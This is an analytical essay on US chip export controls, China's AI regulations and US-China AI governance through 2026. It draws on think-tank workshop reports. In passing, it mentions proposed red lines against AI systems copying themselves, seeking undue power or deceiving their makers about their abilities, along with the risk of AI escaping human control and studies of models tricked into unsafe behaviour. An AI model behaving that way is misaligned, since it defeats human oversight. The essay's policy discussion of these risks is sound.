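Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The best-known setback for this policy is the Mate 60 Pro, a Huawei phone with a chip that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced with seven-nanometre technology. Smaller numbers mean more advanced generations, and TSMC and Samsung had already reached five nanometres and below. Speakers at the 2023 workshop attributed SMIC's success to technical loopholes, generous licensing and equipment that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the rules took effect.

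CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from the same phone that China was still behind the state of the art but had narrowed the gap despite American efforts. It added that the multilateral controls Washington wanted had only just begun. The workshop speakers thought allies were essential, because when only one country bans a sale, a competitor in another country gets it. American companies had their own reasons to resist, since in 2022 China accounted for about 64 per cent of Qualcomm's revenue, 48 per cent of Texas Instruments' and 31 per cent of the equipment maker Lam Research's.

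The speakers also cited an estimate that US controls covered less than 1 per cent of all semiconductors in China. The low share is less of a weakness than it sounds, because Washington was targeting only the most advanced chips. They had more serious doubts about the August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing, which left investors to judge what threatened national security and to report it. CIGI records no clear effect of the US measures on China's chip industry by then, though one might still come. Beijing was responding with a third round of the Big Fund, worth $41 billion, and with legal countermeasures such as a list of "unreliable" foreign entities.

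A year later, speakers at the November 2024 workshop similarly judged that the chip restrictions had done little to slow Chinese AI models in the short term but could hinder them in the long run. Chinese companies were adapting by building on openly available models such as Meta's Llama, and by using a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing power by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. Alibaba and Tencent also favoured open models, according to CIGI, to sell more quickly, reach foreign users and get around US controls.

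The evidence for a small effect was weak. Speakers said that Chinese models were approaching GPT-4, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, 20 months before the meeting. Nobody could say how good the Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

### Chinese equipment and chips since 2025

China has since made progress with its own equipment. MERICS, a German research institute, reports that in September 2025 SMIC tested a Chinese-made lithography machine that can produce seven-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, without ASML's most advanced tools. An essay in American Affairs, a US policy journal, calls the American strategy a failure. It describes about 2,000 companies grouped around Huawei across the chip supply chain, with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography alone. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants roughly 70 per cent self-sufficiency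 by 2028.

That seems premature. SMIC was only testing the machine, and the company had already reached seven nanometres with the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. The new equipment would make SMIC less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would not make its chips more advanced. Even if Ren's target were met, roughly 30 per cent would still come from abroad.

The long-term warning from the 2024 workshop may therefore still prove right for AI. Since February 2025, Huawei's cloud business has offered DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, so Chinese chips can run a finished model for paying customers. Training a new frontier model is a different task, and a chip shortage would probably hurt it most.

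## China's AI rules and its part in international AI governance

A Chinese company has to satisfy the CAC, the internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the public. China regulates AI mostly by type of product, and it started earlier than most countries. Binding rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for AI-made or altered media in January 2023, and for generative AI services in August 2023.

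Alex He does not seem to have published his own assessment of these rules, though invited specialists discussed them at the 2022 and 2024 CIGI workshops. His views on AI in the 2026 commentary are about China's diplomacy and its open models.

### From news feeds to chatbots

A recommendation algorithm picks the videos, advertisements or products that a user sees, usually on the basis of what the same person looked at or bought before. The 2022 rules also cover software that sets delivery drivers' schedules. As CIGI describes them, a company has to:

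- tell users when it is targeting them with recommendations, and let them switch to generic content
- show users the keywords it has attached to them, and delete those keywords
- avoid discriminatory tags, such as a user's religion or ethnicity
- keep its algorithms from faking likes and comments, violating labour rights or imposing unfair price differences
- register the algorithm with the CAC and undergo a security assessment, if the algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

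Speakers at the 2022 workshop thought this gave Chinese users more rights over algorithms than users anywhere else had. That was a fair claim at the time, but since August 2023 the European Union has also required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Chinese rules also tell companies to uphold "mainstream values" and "positive energy" without defining either term. Unlike with the off switch, a company has no way to check whether its feed is positive enough, so it will probably remove more content than the regulator would have asked for.

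The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", the use of AI to make or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify their users' real identities, screen inputs and outputs, and have a way to correct rumours. If a tool edits people's faces or voices, the provider must remind users to get those people's consent. Anything that could mislead the public, such as a face swap, needs a visible label.

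The generative AI measures followed the release of ChatGPT. They require companies to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. Output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert the state. If a model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

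In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical standards for these duties. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid those subjects. By the 2024 workshop the government had approved more than 100 large language models.

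### Labels and artificial companions

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. If they find no label but detect traces of AI, they must mark the item as suspected AI content. Metadata is easy to remove, so the system will probably catch careless users more often than determined forgers.

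The 2026 rules on human-like AI cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form emotional ties with users. The draft the CAC published in December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It also banned chatbots that pose as an elderly user's relatives. Most of this is ordinary consumer protection, although the draft also required training data to reflect core socialist values.

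One of the better observations from the 2022 workshop was that Chinese regulators behave like start-ups, "failing fast and early". They issue a broad rule, see what works, and follow it with narrower ones, which is easier in a one-party system because they face less opposition. The labelling rules, for example, followed broader rules on deep synthesis. The workshop's claim that China's AI rules borrowed extensively from the EU, especially its classification of AI by risk, is less convincing. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal in November 2022, and the main Chinese rules sort AI by what the product does.

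### Censors, scholars and companies

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, accepts that control of information was the original motive for the rules, but finds that scholars, journalists, companies and several ministries also shaped them. The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of the Party's alarm at news apps that let software choose the headlines. They took up the treatment of delivery drivers after a Chinese magazine exposed the drivers' punishing schedules in 2020. The term "deep synthesis" comes partly from Tencent, which promoted it as a more neutral name than "deepfake". Speakers at the 2024 workshop likewise said that regulators sometimes adopt specifications that companies wrote for themselves.

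Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who explained the platform campaign as industrial policy, focuses more on enforcement. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the strict wording of China's rules obscures a lenient policy. Beijing polices politically sensitive content but otherwise lightly regulates an industry it needs in its competition with the United States. She warns that this could let dangers build up until they cause a crisis.

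China loosened its generative AI measures between the draft and the final version. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on its own in April 2023, and scholars and companies criticised it. Seven agencies issued the final text that July, including the planning agency and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which are responsible for growth. The draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires only "effective measures" to improve it. The final version also exempts models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Local rules could be looser still. The Centre for International Governance Innovation reports that an AI start-up in Shenzhen would face no punishment if a test product went wrong, as long as it did not threaten national security, the public interest or anyone's safety.

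Zhang's account better explains why the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing so many models. But leniency towards industry doesn't explain why drivers and lonely teenagers got any protection, and Sheehan's account is more useful there.

Neither policy is fixed, however. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle since 2017 in which Beijing tightens control when it believes its technology and economy are strong and favors growth when it believes they are weak. On this view, Beijing was lenient in 2023 because it felt behind, and confidence after DeepSeek's success could bring tighter rules. The human-like AI rules may be an early example, though one set of rules about companions is weak evidence.

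### Whose safety?

The harshest judgment in the 2024 workshop report is that China's AI "safety" rules mainly protect the Communist Party and the state, and have more to do with regime stability than with safe algorithms. Part of the difficulty in interpreting these rules is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document about AI *anquan* may concern dangerous pathogens or forbidden opinions.

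The rules in force mostly support the judgment. Violations of core socialist values come first among the 31 risks that companies must test for. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, adds that Chinese models retain the Party's information controls when people abroad adopt them, and that the framework China promotes internationally contains no commitments on rights.

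But the same workshop report also contains considerable evidence against the harsher judgment. It notes that the Politburo stressed preventing AI risks in April 2023 and that a Party plenum in 2024 proposed oversight systems for AI safety. Chinese researchers were studying the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and prominent experts wanted companies to spend 10 to 20 per cent of their resources on governance, safety and ethics. CIGI does not reconcile this evidence with that judgment, probably because the two came from different speakers.

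The report also says that China was preparing two comprehensive laws, an AI Law and an "AI Model Law 2.0". The second is a template for legislators, not a government bill. Scholars led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Alex He used to work, drafted it. The speakers expected the official law to include safety measures for the most general AI systems. Two years later, China still had no comprehensive AI law, only a general article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law.

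Since the workshop, concern about extreme risks has become more prominent in China. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. The association is China's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and other countries, and it has given a platform to experts who worry about catastrophe. Xi called for AI to remain under human control in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

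Official guidance had already moved in this direction in September 2025, when the cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that added a principle of preventing loss of control over AI. Companies don't have to follow the framework, however.

All this makes the workshop's judgment less convincing as an account of what Chinese leaders worry about, or at least of what they say they worry about. It still fairly describes the binding rules, which deal much more with what a chatbot tells the public than with whether a company could lose control of it. The two concerns are also less opposed than the workshop report suggests, because an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Even a leadership interested only in its own survival would have a reason to prevent that.

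### Outside the Western forums

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, and took part in the Seoul summit the following year. Speakers at the 2024 workshop nevertheless said that China faced exclusion from some Western-led initiatives, such as "the US AI Safety Summit". This probably refers to the meeting of national AI safety institutes that opened in San Francisco, without China, the day after the workshop. The speakers could not tell whether China would have a meaningful role in the bodies then emerging to deal with the most advanced AI.

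China had been launching its own AI governance initiatives. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) list a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in 2024 and a governance action plan in 2025. The 2023 initiative, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI is an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, so it has reasons to look for such signals. China had also started an AI policy dialogue with Africa and an AI centre with the BRICS group of large emerging economies. According to the workshop report, these efforts could deepen the divisions in global AI governance.

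The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has so far borne out that warning. He notes that none of its 29 initial signatories is Western. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African states. Its early work is mainly practical. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union. He expects China to pay for much of this, and he thinks WAICO may become more a China-centred coalition against Western technology controls than a universal forum.

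Xi's speech at the launch made the same appeal. He warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) connect the phrase with an old Chinese narrative about the harm done by missing earlier technological revolutions. Sheehan, in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads the speech as a stronger version of an offer China has made for more than three years, to be the open partner that helps others build their own AI. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), in the Australian journal The Strategist, dismisses the campaign as largely self-serving. It probably is, but an African government that needs engineers may not care about China's motives for training them.

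WAICO may not do much to shape actual rules. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* suggests that WAICO may be most useful to China as a standing group of supporters at the UN and a channel for selling Chinese AI. Norms would then spread with the models and data centres, as He's paper on the Digital Silk Road expected technical standards to spread with networks. That mechanism worked poorly for facial recognition. It could work better for language models, because a model's built-in refusals reach its users without any committee's approval. CEIAS also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than Western ones to trick into unsafe behaviour, and that weakness would spread in the same way.

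### How long the models stay open

China's appeal to developing countries depends on having good models to share. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone may download and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without such models, Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support.

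He believes the openness will continue "for now", because it wins users abroad and reduces dependence on Western platforms while China is catching up. He cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who says his company loses little by publishing a model, because others would still need the engineering to run it cheaply. But He sees signs of change. Beijing has reportedly tried to keep AI specialists from leaving, it forced Meta to abandon a $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and the *Financial Times* has reported controls on foreign access to the most advanced models.

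Later evidence fits the cautious half of his forecast. By October 2026, Fedasiuk thought that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing as moving towards treating different models differently. If so, WAICO's members might get the second-best ones. This may matter less than it sounds, because Chinese models have spread in Africa and Latin America largely by being cheap and easy to adapt.

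### The security dilemma

In a "security dilemma", one country's defensive steps look like threats to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. Speakers at the 2024 workshop applied this idea to AI. They said American limits on chips pushed China to speed up its AI work, especially for the military, and the results alarmed Washington further. Even civilian successes such as ChatGPT and AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go players, looked like potential military technology to the other side. The speakers most feared that haste would lead countries to use poorly tested AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

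The security dilemma explains part of the rivalry, but a pure security dilemma requires two countries that mainly want to be safe. The workshop report itself says that China aims for AI supremacy by 2030 and that the United States has made AI leadership a priority since 2019. Reassurance helps much less when both countries want to be first than when they fear each other. Wong and Fedasiuk's complaint about China's governance initiatives is largely about this competition, since they fear for the market position of American AI companies.

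CIGI records three groups of remedies. The first is confidence-building through communication channels, transparency agreements and ways of managing an AI crisis. The second is a set of international safety standards. The third is arms control, including limits on AI weapons, a promise not to use them first, and rules for AI in nuclear command systems.

Three days before the workshop, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The report places this agreement in San Francisco, but the leaders reached it in Lima, where the 2024 Asia-Pacific summit took place. It was a small step and fairly easy to take, since neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

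The workshop also discussed "red lines", which would define the worst outcomes in advance, with early warning systems to show when AI was approaching them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities.

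Rival countries can agree on such a list of red lines because none of them gains from crossing one. Measuring how close a model is to crossing each line is much harder. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but "undue power" has no obvious test, and each country would have to trust the other's results. The workshop suggested building trust first on easier shared problems, such as fraud and biased data.

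### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they also agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

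*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name they give the talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers this one. The name doesn't mean the talks are limited to machines more capable than people.

The incident channel is close to the first remedy the 2024 workshop proposed. The workshop's worry about exclusion also now looks dated in one respect, because China has direct talks with the country whose companies build the strongest models. Nothing comparable has happened on arms control.

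The channel's value will depend on details that were still missing in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Chatham House describes an incident at OpenAI that happened in a private research environment, before the voluntary American scheme would have allowed an audit. Unless companies have to tell their own governments about such incidents quickly, Washington and Beijing may have nothing to report, even if the channel works.
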